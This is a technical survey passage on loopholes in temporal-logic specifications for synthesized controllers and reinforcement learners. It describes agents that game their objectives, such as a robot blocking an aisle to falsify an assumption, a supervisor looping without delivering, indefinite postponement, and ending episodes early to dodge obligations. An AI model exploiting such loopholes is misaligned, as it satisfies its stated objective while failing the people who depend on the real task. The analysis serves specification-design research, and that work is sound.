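Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare the problem to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player. They want a controller to meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold, do as well as possible when they don't, keep trying when success isn't certain, and help the environment satisfy the assumptions. None of the approaches they reviewed achieves all four goals.

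They express the differences between approaches as payoffs:

| Assumption | Guarantee | Plain implication | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Holds | Fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fails | Holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Fails | Fails | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Bloem and colleagues intend only the order of the numbers to matter, but their sizes also matter to a learner that maximizes expected reward. Under the error-resilient payoffs, a robot that blocks the aisle and delivers nothing gets 1 for certain. If it leaves the aisle open, it gets 2 when it delivers and 0 when it doesn't, so blocking has the higher expected reward whenever its chance of delivering is below one half. The cooperative payoffs remove that incentive, but they also give nothing to a robot whose cart has broken down, even if the robot didn't cause the breakdown.

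GR(1) synthesis already has a partial safeguard, because it usually uses a stricter form of the implication. The controller must keep its safety guarantees, which a single bad step can break, for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a system that must grant each request at the next step, assuming that requests keep coming and that none is repeated before it is granted. Under the plain implication, the system can refuse every grant, because the environment must then break an assumption by either repeating a request or no longer making any. The strict form rules this out, because the system breaks its guarantee first. If the guarantee is only that a grant comes eventually, no single step breaks it, and the system can again refuse for ever.

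Bloem and colleagues also describe two standards from earlier work on event-based controllers. An assumption-preserving system never prevents the environment from meeting its assumptions. A best-effort system may do so only when no system could achieve the guarantees otherwise. A check proposed in the same work tests whether the specification lets the environment meet its assumptions whatever the system does. If it does, every controller is assumption-preserving. The version of the maze with jumping passes this check, but the original fails it, and most shared spaces would fail it too.

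Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) likewise synthesize controllers that don't prevent any assumption from being met, even when they could (*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*).

Authors can also word the assumption so that the robot can't make it false. Maoz and Ringert assumed that a loaded forklift driving forward eventually finds a station, unless it stops or backs up. Without the exception, the forklift could make the assumption false by setting off and then stopping in the middle of the floor. For the delivery robot, the author could write GF(clear ∨ robot in aisle) on the left-hand side. Parking in the aisle then keeps the assumption true, so the robot still has to make its deliveries. In the maze, though, an exception for standing on the other robot's goal wouldn't cover standing in the passage, so the author has to foresee every way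 one robot could block the other.

Bloem and colleagues note that forcing a violation of the assumption may be what the designer wants if the environment really is an adversary. In that case, the specification needs no repair. Forcing a violation is not acceptable when the assumption describes what another component is supposed to do.

### Breaking an assumption by giving up

A robot can make an assumption false without obstructing anyone. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) synthesized supervisors for robots, which are programs that start actions such as moving or placing an item and react to their reported success or failure. If the environment may fail every attempt, no supervisor can guarantee finishing, so whoever writes the specification has to assume that repeated attempts will eventually succeed.

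The assumption GF(active → X completed) is too weak to ensure that repeated attempts at an action eventually succeed, because it holds whenever the action is inactive infinitely often. If a supervisor logs each failure before retrying, the action is inactive during logging, so the environment can fail every attempt without violating the assumption. In a river-crossing puzzle, this made the specification unrealizable.

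The natural correction is to add a "pending" flag that stays on from the first attempt until the action succeeds, and to assume GF(pending → X completed). The supervisor can still make this assumption false by never retrying the action. In a simulated delivery task, one synthesized supervisor entered a loop of three states in which it kept trying to place an item and never again tried to move the robot. The flag for the move stayed on, but the move could not succeed because the supervisor was no longer attempting it. This made the assumption false, so the supervisor satisfied its specification without completing the delivery.

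Before synthesis, a test called well-separation can catch an assumption that the robot can make false. The tester replaces the robot's goals with an impossible one and checks whether the robot can still win. If it can, it must be winning by making an assumption false. Conner and colleagues added this test to their software, along with an audit that searches the finished controller for loops with no path to the goal.

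The well-separation test and the audit can disagree. In the river puzzle and a coffee-making task, specifications with the pending flag also failed the well-separation test, but the controllers that slugs extracted from them passed the audit. A bad assumption makes the loophole available, and whether a controller uses it depends on which valid strategy the tool happens to return. That choice can depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the variables. In another version of the coffee task, slugs returned one strategy for 22 of 40 random orderings and a different one for the other 18.

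Conner and colleagues recommend dropping the assumption and weakening the guarantee to GF(finished ∨ an attempt failed). Without the pending flag, this was the only formulation that gave working controllers in all six of their comparisons, under both ways of encoding the actions. But endless failures also satisfy this guarantee. In synthesis, the controller can't exploit this because the environment decides whether an attempt fails. A learner in a physical simulator might exploit it, for instance by repeatedly trying to grip a parcel that is out of reach.

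### When an assumption fails at run time

An environment may violate its assumptions even when the controller did nothing to cause it, and the implication then holds whatever the controller does. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) gives the example of a vacuum robot that must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. The robot can satisfy this specification by blocking a door. If a door jams for some other reason, the robot can also stop visiting all the other rooms without violating the specification.

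Their method computes in advance one strategy for every subset of the assumptions. Each strategy achieves as many guarantees as that subset permits, and always leaves the environment able to meet all of its assumptions. While the robot runs, a monitor for each door estimates whether the door is still in use. No finite observation can settle this, since a closed door might open later, so the monitor keeps a score. The score returns to 1 whenever the door opens and is multiplied by 1 − α at each step when the door stays closed. Each opening also reduces α, so the score then falls more slowly. With α at 0.1, ten steps without an opening lower the score to 0.35. If the next opening halves α, the same wait lowers it only to 0.60. The robot chooses among its strategies at random, with probabilities based on the scores.

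Krishna and colleagues proved that the robot eventually settles on the right strategy, and in their benchmarks this took at most a few hundred steps. The proof requires that doors in use open at bounded intervals, and that the robot's movements don't affect which doors stay in use as long as it blocks none of them. A cart driver who stops using an aisle after meeting the robot there a few times would violate the second condition.

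Other researchers change the specification after a violation. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, weaken the assumptions to fit what happened and give up as few guarantees as possible. Their example is an arbiter that controls access to a shared bus and may not grant access while the bus is locked. The original specification assumes that the bus is never locked. When this proves false, they consider the weaker assumption that the bus is unlocked whenever the arbiter grants access, which keeps every guarantee.

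This repair creates a new loophole. The assumption "whenever there is a grant, the bus is unlocked" is logically equivalent to "while the bus is locked, there is no grant", which is one of the arbiter's own guarantees. Under a plain implication, the arbiter could make the assumption false by granting access to a locked bus, and it would then have no further obligations. Georgescu and colleagues also suggest assuming that the bus is unlocked infinitely often, which is safer because the arbiter has no control over the lock.

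Another option is to give the robot new skills. In *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes skills after a violation, and a synthesis tool checks whether the specification is realizable with them. In one case, a cup becomes empty while the robot is carrying it towards an area where empty cups are forbidden, and the new skill takes the robot back the way it came.

### What carries over to trained learners

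All of this evidence comes from synthesis and doesn't show how often a trained learner would break an assumption. The FrozenLake learners avoided a trigger of their own rather than obstructing another agent.

There is still reason to expect the problem, because GF a → GF g is equivalent to FG ¬a ∨ GF g, which means that either a eventually stops happening for good or g keeps happening. The first half has the same form as FG docked, so the learner can also satisfy it through a guess transition. In the maze, the learner can guess that the other robot will never reach its goal again. After that guess, a single visit by the other robot to its goal would make the run fail, and the learner can prevent that visit by standing in the way.

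The reward may further encourage blocking. If the engineer rewards every visit to an accepting state, a robot that has guessed and blocked can collect the reward at every step, while one that takes turns collects it only once per round of its goals. Blocking also takes little exploration to find, since the robot only has to enter the passage and stop.

An engineer could easily test this in the maze by training learners on the implication while the other robot moves at random, then counting the runs in which the assumption fails. Because these counts don't show whether the learner caused a failure, the engineer should also freeze each trained policy and check, from every state it can reach, whether the other robot still has a route to its goals. This check matters more when several agents learn at once, because an agent that has often been blocked may stop trying to cross, and its later traces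 would look like those of an agent that had no reason to cross.

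## Writing "eventually" goals when the learner can wait

A robot that accepts requests and keeps out of the cart's way can still delay its deliveries. The formula G(request → F delivery) sets no time limit, so a delivery can come nine steps or nine million steps after a request and still satisfy it.

### Why no observation can prove the robot late

Computer scientists divide requirements into two kinds. A safety property rules out some bad event, and a liveness property demands some good one. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the second idea precise and set it beside a definition of the first:

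- P is a safety property if every endless trace that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- P is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies P.

The delivery robot's rule G(¬hazard) is a safety property, because nothing the robot does later can undo a step into a hazardous area. Its delivery rule is a liveness property, because a robot that hasn't delivered by step 10,000 can still satisfy the rule by delivering at step 10,001. An observer would have to watch the whole infinite run to show that the robot had broken this rule, as Lamport (2019) explains in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* for the formula "eventually x = 3".

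Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. This helps an author find the part of a formula that has no time limit. For instance, ¬delivery U pickup combines "no delivery before the first pickup" with "a pickup eventually happens". A robot that never picks anything up violates only the second part, and a finite log is never enough to detect that violation.

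The definition of liveness counts every conceivable continuation, including those the environment can't produce. In an example of Lamport's, x starts at 1, each change multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7, and x must be odd infinitely often. The requirement that x be odd infinitely often is a liveness property, but a single multiplication by an even number makes it impossible to meet. Similarly, a robot that waits until its battery is flat can no longer reach its goal, so waiting is harmless only while the goal stays reachable.

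While the learner can wait, the satisfaction probability doesn't depend on the delay. A learner that maximizes this probability should therefore accept any finite delay in return for any gain. If the aisles are slightly safer at night, and waiting 10,000 steps raises the chance of success from 0.980 to 0.981, the robot should wait. If the designer objects to that delay, the specification has a loophole. Translating the formula into an automaton doesn't close it, because a Büchi condition sets no limit on the time between accepting visits (Almagor, Hirshfeld and Kupferman, *Promptness in ω-regular automata*, 2010). According to *From Liveness to Promptness* (Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi), designers tend to write "eventually" when they mean within some bound they haven't worked out.

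A robot that delays forever violates the formula, which lowers the satisfaction probability. But at each step, the learner can still assign postponing as high a value as acting now.

### When waiting ties with acting

Hahn and colleagues give an example with one product state and two actions, which this report calls "deliver" and "wait". "Deliver" loops back to the state through an accepting transition, and "wait" loops back through a non-accepting one.

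A learner that always delivers satisfies the formula with certainty, so "deliver" has the value 1. Waiting returns the learner to the same state, where it can still deliver from then on, so "wait" also has the value 1.

Both values are correct because each assumes the best possible behaviour after the first action. But a greedy learner faces the same tie again at the next step. If it always breaks the tie in favour of waiting, it waits forever and satisfies the formula with probability 0, even though waiting has value 1 at every step. The mistake comes from turning the values into a policy one step at a time. It is not a loophole or a translation gap, because the waiting policy fails the formula and also earns less than the best return.

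Hahn and colleagues' tool, Mungojerrie, avoids the trap by choosing uniformly at random among the actions tied for the highest value. In the one-state example, the chance of n waits in a row is 1/2ⁿ, so the learner delivers infinitely often with probability 1. The method also works in larger products. None of the tied actions lowers the chance of success, and from any state with a positive value, some sequence of them leads to an accepting transition. A learner that keeps choosing at random will eventually follow such a sequence.

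Random mixing depends on the ties being real. One of the tool's test cases has two routes. The first passes through accepting transitions but ends where the learner can never accept again. The second has no accepting transitions until it reaches a region where the learner can accept forever. The tool turns acceptance into reward by ending a run as a success with a small probability at each accepting transition. When that probability was too large, Q-learning rated the routes as equal after 20,000 episodes. The tool then mixed them and satisfied the formula half of the time, although the second route alone succeeds every time. When the probability of ending a run was small enough, the tie disappeared and the satisfaction probability rose to 1.

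A discount factor just below 1 also breaks the tie, because each wait then slightly reduces the return. However, discounting can rank policies in the wrong order.

### When a dead end can have any value

Without discounting, a learner's values can also simply be wrong. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, studied a widely used reward scheme with two discount factors. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts everything after it by γ_B. All other states give no reward and discount by γ. Several research groups set γ to 1 so that time between accepting visits costs nothing, as in the eventual discounting of Voloshin and colleagues. A run that keeps visiting accepting states then earns

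(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1,

and the expected return approximates the satisfaction probability when γ_B is close to 1.

The learner estimates its values from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of each state equal to its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. Xuan and colleagues' counterexample has three states. From s₁, one action leads to s₂, which is accepting, and the other leads to s₃, which isn't. Both s₂ and s₃ loop back to themselves for ever. With γ = 1, their equations are

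V(s₂) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V(s₂), which gives V(s₂) = 1, and

V(s₃) = V(s₃), which is true of any number.

The correct value of s₃ is 0, because the learner never earns any reward there. But if the learner's estimate happens to be 2, the dead end looks twice as good as success, and further visits to s₃ won't correct the estimate.

Xuan and colleagues proved that the true values are the equation's only solution if γ is below 1. If γ is 1, the same holds once the values in every rejecting component are fixed at 0. A rejecting component is a group of states that are all reachable from one another, that the policy can't leave, and that include no accepting state. Inside such a group, the equation only relates the values to each other, so they have to be set separately.

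Applying this condition directly requires knowing which components are rejecting, and a learner that starts without a model of its environment doesn't know that. In a small problem, starting every entry in the value table at 0 is enough, because the updates then leave s₃ at 0. Engineers sometimes start the table high instead, to encourage exploration. Suppose both actions in the one-state example start at 2, with γ_B at 0.99 and γ at 1. The estimate for "deliver" falls towards 0.01 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.99. The update for "wait" moves its estimate towards the higher of the two, which is its own, so it stays at 2. The learner then waits for ever, and nothing it experiences contradicts its estimate. Starting at 0 gives less protection in a neural network, where an update for one state also shifts the estimates for others.

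### When each postponement earns a little more

Waiting doesn't benefit the robot in these examples, but it can when the objective combines a required goal with an ordinary reward. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) adds an acceptance condition to a reward machine. The learner must first maximize its chance of meeting the condition and then, among the policies that do so, maximize its discounted reward.

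They prove that such an objective may have no best policy. In their example, the learner chooses between two actions at every step. One gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the learner must take the unrewarded action infinitely often. Suppose the robot earns its reward by sweeping the floor, and its duty is to deliver. If it sweeps for n steps and only delivers after that, its return with a discount factor of λ is

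1 + λ + … + λⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ).

With λ at 0.99, this comes to 63.4 for 100 steps of sweeping, 99.3 for 500 and 99.996 for 1,000. The robot can reach 100 only by sweeping for ever, which violates its duty. Any policy that fulfils the duty therefore earns less than another that fulfils it later. The problem comes from combining the two halves of the objective, since in a finite environment a discounted reward alone always has a best policy, and so does an LTL formula alone.

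Hahn and colleagues settle for a policy that comes as close to the limit as the engineer wants. Their method learns one policy for the reward and another for the duty. The robot follows the first until the remaining reward falls below a chosen tolerance, then switches permanently to the second. With λ at 0.99 and a tolerance of 1 point out of 100, it switches after 459 steps; with a tolerance of 0.1, it switches after 688. The robot meets its duty with the highest possible probability, but getting closer to the best return makes the customers wait longer.

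Hahn and colleagues also suggest their construction for a boat-racing game whose designers rewarded hitting targets and assumed that the learner would finish the race. The engineer would keep the reward for targets and add a requirement to finish eventually, which would rule out circling the targets forever. But if circling earns more reward than finishing, the learner would probably still circle for as long as the tolerance allows.

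### The procrastination paradox

A similar problem arises for agents that choose their actions by proving theorems. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers an agent that departs from a default action only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. Its goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. By default the agent presses the button now, but it can instead do nothing and face the same choice at the next step, with the same code.

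The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

In their formal version, the value of waiting equals the value of whatever the agent does next. If the agent waits again, the equation reduces to V(wait) = V(wait), the same equation that Xuan and colleagues found for the dead end. A reinforcement learner can get a false value for waiting from a bad starting estimate, whereas here the false value comes from the agent's trust that anything its successor proves is true.

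To trust a successor that uses the same axioms, the agent must assume that those axioms prove only truths. By theorems of Gödel and Löb, a consistent system of this kind can't prove that about itself. An agent that uses standard set theory therefore can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. But it also can't justify harmless changes to its own code, because it can't prove that the changed version will reason correctly. This is known as the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein and Soares warn that a solution to it must not bring the paradox back.

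One partial solution gives each successor a slightly weaker set of axioms, which its predecessor can trust. An agent that starts seven levels above the weakest set can justify rewriting itself only seven times this way. This sets a deadline for pressing the button, because the agent cannot justify an eighth postponement.

The other solution they discuss allows an unlimited series of successors, but only for claims that a finite observation could refute, such as "the system causes no disaster up to time t" for every t. This excludes "the button eventually gets pressed" but includes comparisons of discounted rewards, because discounting limits how much reward can still come after any given step. An agent that values a prompt press more than a late one can then trust its successors without the false reassurance.

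Reinforcement learners don't prove theorems, so the paradox is no evidence about what they do in practice. A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* found it hard to take seriously even for the agents it describes, because many reasoning systems fail on infinite decision problems and such problems seemed unlikely to arise. That is a fair point about robots, which all stop eventually, but an engineer who trains one on an endless-run formula without discounting has still set it an infinite problem. The paradox also doesn't depend on proof. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probability-based system designed to get round the Löbian obstacle runs into the paradox in almost the same form.

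### Ways to limit delay

An author can change what "eventually" means. The table compares four policies for reaching a goal that is always one step away. It shows satisfaction probabilities for plain LTL and for a deadline, a verdict for prompt LTL, and an average score for discounted LTL.

| Policy | Plain F goal | Deadline of 50 steps | Prompt LTL | Discounted LTL, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
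| Reach the goal at step 10 | 1 | 1 | Satisfied | 0.904 |
| Reach the goal at step 1,000 | 1 | 0 | Satisfied | 0.00004 |
| Toss a coin at each step and go on heads | 1 | Almost 1 | Violated | 0.980 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 0 | Violated | 0 |

The deadline operator F≤k requires the goal to be met within k steps. It abbreviates a formula built from nested X operators, and it turns the liveness property into a safety property, so a finite trace can prove that the robot was late. Kupferman and colleagues note two drawbacks. Whoever writes the formula has to know k in advance, and a large k makes the automaton large. With a limit of 50 steps, the robot's automaton grows from three states to 52 because it must count the steps since the oldest unmet request. In an environment with 400 states, the product grows from 1,200 states to as many as 20,800.

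A deadline also creates a sharp cutoff that the author may not want. A delivery at step 50 counts as a complete success and one at step 51 as a complete failure, and the robot gains nothing by arriving earlier than it must. One missed deadline makes the whole rule false, so a robot with a sparse acceptance reward then has no further reason to deliver anything. If requests keep coming forever and each delivery independently has a 1% chance of being late, the chance of meeting the first n deadlines is 0.99ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. If no policy can avoid such a risk, every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0, so that probability can't be used to rank good policies above bad ones.

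In Prompt LTL, Kupferman and colleagues add an operator that requires some bound on the wait without fixing its size. A system satisfies the formula if a single bound k holds for all of its runs. In one of their examples, a controller has to keep its output on, switch it off once when an input signal first drops, and then keep it on for good. A controller can always do this, but no single bound on the wait holds for all runs, because the environment decides when the signal drops.

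With the prompt "eventually" operator, deciding whether a controller exists is no harder in the worst case than for plain LTL. The method colours the steps of each run red or green in alternating blocks, and requires each prompt goal to come true within two blocks. A controller with n states can't keep a block going for more than n + 1 steps, because it would otherwise repeat a state and could loop for ever without changing colour. Every wait is therefore at most 2n + 2 steps. For a controller with 1,000 states, that limit is 2,002 steps, which may be far longer than the person who wrote the goal had in mind.

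Prompt LTL fits reinforcement learning less well. Any run that reaches its goal does so after a finite wait, so a reward computed from that run alone can't show whether one bound holds for all runs. Randomness can also make a policy violate a prompt formula. The coin-tossing policy in the table, which is Mungojerrie's solution to the value tie, almost always reaches the goal within a few steps, but for every bound k there is a small chance that it takes longer, so it violates the formula. A robot whose wheels sometimes slip could fail for the same reason.

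In *Discounting in LTL*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) argue against fixed bounds because the distinction between "near" and "far" is gradual. They replace LTL's yes-or-no verdict with a score between 0 and 1 that falls as the wait grows. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to learned policies in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*. There, F goal is worth λⁿ if the goal first comes true at step n, and G safe is worth 1 − λⁿ if the first violation comes at step n.

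The main gain from discounting is that a learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of mistakes bounded in advance, without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. No algorithm can guarantee this for every LTL formula. Suppose a robot must stay in a safe spot and has two actions, one perfectly safe and one that slips with a tiny probability δ. The robot cannot tell which is which in any fixed number of trials unless it knows how small δ might be, yet in an endless run the wrong choice is certain to fail. With discounting, a slip that probably comes very late hardly changes the score, and Alur and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves the guarantee for discounted LTL.

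The same tolerance weakens the "always" rules. With λ at 0.99, a robot that enters a hazard at step 500 still scores 0.993 on G(¬hazard). Almagor and colleagues' logic includes both ordinary and discounted operators, so a designer can discount the F in the delivery rule and leave the G strict. The rule's score then equals the score of its slowest delivery. If delays are random and unbounded, an endless run will include arbitrarily slow deliveries, so the score tends to 0 under any policy. Alur and colleagues' guarantee also no longer applies, since it requires discounting on every operator.

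Discounting can even make delay optimal. Suppose a robot should stay quiet and should also make a delivery, but can't deliver quietly. Under plain LTL, every policy scores 0. In discounted LTL, the score of two joined requirements is the lower of their two scores, so a robot that stays quiet for k steps and then delivers gets the lower of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ. The robot does best by waiting until the two are about equal, which takes 69 steps with λ at 0.99 and 693 with λ at 0.999. Alur and colleagues analyse a conflict of this form. They also show that when a formula's operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. They leave open whether an algorithm can compute that policy, even when the environment is fully known. When all the operators share one discount factor, they can translate the formula into a reward machine, and finite memory is enough.

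**Expiring operators.** Geometric LTL (GLTL), which Littman, Topcu and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning in 2017, gives each temporal operator a fixed chance of expiring at every step. F goal succeeds if the goal comes true before the operator expires, so the robot has a random deadline. If the operator survives each step with probability 0.99, it survives ten steps with probability 0.904, which matches the discounted score in the table. The two logics therefore rank policies the same way for a single "eventually", but GLTL has the advantage that its score is the probability of a definite event. Alur and colleagues object that the meaning of GLTL is unclear when one operator is inside another. The delivery rule has that form, with an F inside a G.

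## Choosing where the episode ends

Training adds a limit on delay beyond any set by the formula, because the engineer has to stop each run at some point and reset the environment. The learner can't receive a sparse acceptance reward until the run stops. Resets also keep the learner from spending all its time in one part of the environment, so engineers use time limits even for tasks with no natural end, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

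### What a learner can guarantee

Stopping the run also has a theoretical benefit. No algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for every LTL formula, as we saw with the robot that couldn't tell a safe action from one that very rarely slips. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, worked out which formulas do allow such a guarantee. For any tolerance ε and failure rate δ, they require an algorithm to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. It must do this in every environment, with a number of samples that grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

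They proved that such an algorithm exists for a formula exactly when the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of a trace always settle it. The formula p ∧ X p is finitary because two steps settle it, while F delivery and G(¬hazard) are not, because no fixed number of steps settles them on every trace.

The proof uses a pair of environments that can look alike for a long time. For example, a robot stands at a door with a red and a blue button, and its goal is F open. In one building, each press of the red button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the blue button jams it permanently with the same probability. Otherwise, a press does nothing. In the other building, the buttons' roles are swapped. A robot that knows which building it is in can satisfy the formula with probability 1 by pressing the correct button until the door opens.

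Until some press has an effect, the robot sees the same data in both buildings. No policy is nearly optimal in both, so in at least one of them the robot's chance of having chosen well is at most one half. The chance that N presses all do nothing is (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of failure in that building is therefore at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ, and keeping it down to δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ at 0.1, this comes to 16 presses if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The robot isn't given p, so no number of presses chosen in advance is enough for every building.

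The argument extends to every formula that isn't finitary. Each has a stretch of events that can repeat any finite number of times without settling whether the formula holds. Repeating the stretch forever gives one verdict, and leaving it in a particular way, however late, gives the opposite. For G(¬hazard), the stretch is a safe step and the way out is a hazard. Yang and colleagues label the states of the two environments with these events, so that a run satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches the state that corresponds to the open door.

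They also ran published learning algorithms on the two-button problem with five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001. For each value, the chance of learning a nearly optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values required more samples.

The theorem does not apply if the engineer knows a lower bound on the transition probabilities, because that bound rules out the worst environments. Otherwise, the engineer can fix the length of the episode. Every formula is finitary on traces of a fixed length, so the guarantee holds again, but only for the formula's meaning on a finite trace, which can differ greatly from its meaning on an infinite one.

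### How a last step changes the formula

LTLf uses the same symbols as LTL, but "always" means at every step up to and including the last, and "eventually" means at one or more of those steps. The meaning changes most for goals about what happens infinitely often.

Suppose a security robot has to keep returning to a checkpoint. Its designer writes the objective as GF checkpoint and trains the robot on episodes of 100 steps. No steps follow step 100, so F checkpoint is true there only if the robot is at the checkpoint. If it is, F checkpoint is also true at every earlier step. The formula is therefore true exactly when the robot is at the checkpoint at the last step.

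On an endless trace, FG checkpoint requires the robot to reach the checkpoint and stay there for good. On a finite trace, it too requires only that the robot be at the checkpoint at the last step, since the robot then stays there from that step until the end. Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022) give this equivalence in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* and illustrate it with a rule that every reviewer eventually reaches a point after which all their submissions get evaluated. On a finite trace, the rule requires this only at the last step.

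A robot that idles next to the checkpoint for 99 steps and enters it on step 100 satisfies the patrol formula, but one that visits on steps 9, 19, 29, ..., 99 fails despite making ten visits, because it is somewhere else on step 100. If every move also carries a 0.1% chance of entering a hazard, the idling robot satisfies both the patrol formula and G(¬hazard) with probability 0.999. For a robot that moves on all 100 steps and finishes at the checkpoint, the probability is about 0.905. Extending the episode to 1,000 steps doesn't help, since the robot can idle for 999 of them.

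With two checkpoints, the formula GF north ∧ GF south requires the robot to be in both places at the last step. No policy can do this, so every policy earns 0 and the learner gets no guidance.

The collapse also makes an assumption easier to break. On a finite trace, GF clear → GF delivery means that if the aisle is clear at the last step, there must be a delivery at that step. The robot can therefore satisfy the formula without delivering anything by driving into the aisle on step 100, and no longer has to block it permanently.

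LTLf has two versions of the "next" operator because the last step of a trace has no next step. Strong next is false at the last step, and weak next is true there. If the only request arrives at the last step, G(request → X acknowledge) fails with strong next and holds with weak next. Choosing the wrong version can make a formula impossible to satisfy. For example, G(X powered) is false on every finite trace under strong next.

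### Judging a request that is still pending

LTLf treats the last step as the real end of the run. If the engineer stopped a run that would have continued, a request that arrived just before the stop may have gone unserved only because the run ended early.

*Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, 2003) defines three ways to judge a truncated trace. If the events before the cut already settle the formula, all three agree. Otherwise, the formula is true under the weak view and false under the strong view. The neutral view is the ordinary finite-trace reading, in which every "eventually" must have come true and every "always" must have held so far. A truncated trace with no delivery and no hazard satisfies F delivery only under the weak view, but it satisfies G(¬hazard) under both the weak and neutral views.

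Eisner and colleagues developed these views for testing hardware. The strong view suits a test that should run until it has confirmed the correct output, while the weak view suits a monitor that runs alongside another test and does not control when that test stops. *Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces* (Bombardelli and Tonetta, 2023) uses a version of the weak view for software components that may crash or never be scheduled again.

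Neither the weak nor the strong view gives a learner a usable reward for the delivery rule. Under the weak view, every finite trace satisfies F delivery and therefore G(request → F delivery), so a robot that never delivers anything earns full reward. Under the strong view, no finite trace satisfies a formula that begins with G, so every robot earns zero reward.

In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) compare logics for monitoring a running system, some of which have verdicts besides true and false. Their earlier logic LTL3 returns true or false only if every possible continuation of the trace would give that verdict, and otherwise returns "inconclusive". The verdict on the delivery robot's rule is always inconclusive, because any trace could continue with a request that the robot ignores for ever or with a prompt delivery. Their four-valued logic RV-LTL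 replaces "inconclusive" with "presumably true" or "presumably false", whichever matches the neutral view's verdict.

*A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) also takes into account how long earlier requests waited. Both of its example traces last seven steps and begin with a request at step 1 that the system grants at step 3. In one, a second request arrives at step 4 and is still pending at the end. It has waited longer than the first request did, so the verdict is "presumably false". In the other, the system grants the second request after two steps as well, and a third arrives at step 7. The verdict is "presumably true" because the system has had no time to respond to the third request.

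The table shows each reading's verdict on a request that is still pending when the trace stops, and what would happen if an engineer based the reward on that verdict.

| Reading | Verdict on the delivery rule | Effect on a learner |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (LTLf) | False | Loses the reward even if the request came too late to serve |
| Weak | True | Never has to deliver |
| Strong | False, as for every finite trace | Can't earn anything |
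| LTL3 | Inconclusive, as for every finite trace | Gets the same reward whatever it does |
| RV-LTL | Presumably false | Same as neutral, if "presumably false" pays nothing |
| Counting | Depends on how long earlier requests waited | Can excuse a late request by serving an earlier one slowly |

The last entry arises because the counting semantics compares a request still pending at the end of the episode with the longest earlier wait. A robot that once took 80 steps to deliver can therefore leave a later request unserved for the final 79. This does no harm when the monitored system wasn't trained on the monitor's verdicts, which is the use Bartocci and colleagues had in mind.

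The "presumably" verdicts can also mislead on long runs. Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider point out that RV-LTL can return "presumably true" after every step of a run that violates the formula. Suppose a robot must eventually settle at either of two docks, written FG left ∨ FG right, but switches docks at every step. The neutral view accepts the trace wherever it stops, because the robot is at one of the docks at that point, even though it never settles at either on the endless run.

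### How a learner can profit from the end

A learner has more ways to exploit the end of an episode if its own actions can end it. Suppose a request arrives at each step with probability 0.05, and a delivery takes ten steps. If every episode lasts 200 steps, a request in any of the last ten cannot be served in time, so under the neutral view even a perfect robot satisfies the delivery rule with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. But if docking ends the episode, the robot can satisfy the rule every time by docking as soon as no request is pending. If the acknowledgement rule uses weak next, the robot can even dock at the step when a request arrives and not have to acknowledge it. These exploits are derived from the semantics, not from observing a trained learner.

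Ending the episode also shortens the time over which every "always" rule must hold. With a 0.1% chance of a hazard at each step, a robot that runs for 1,000 steps satisfies G(¬hazard) with probability 0.37, and one that stops after ten steps does so with probability 0.99. Adding F delivery to the formula only delays the stop until after the first delivery. This too follows from the semantics. An engineer might try to correct it by rewarding the robot for every step it keeps running, but that can cause a different problem. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper with a reward that included a bonus for staying upright. Without discounting, a version that couldn't see how much time was left learned to stay where it was, which still earned the bonus.

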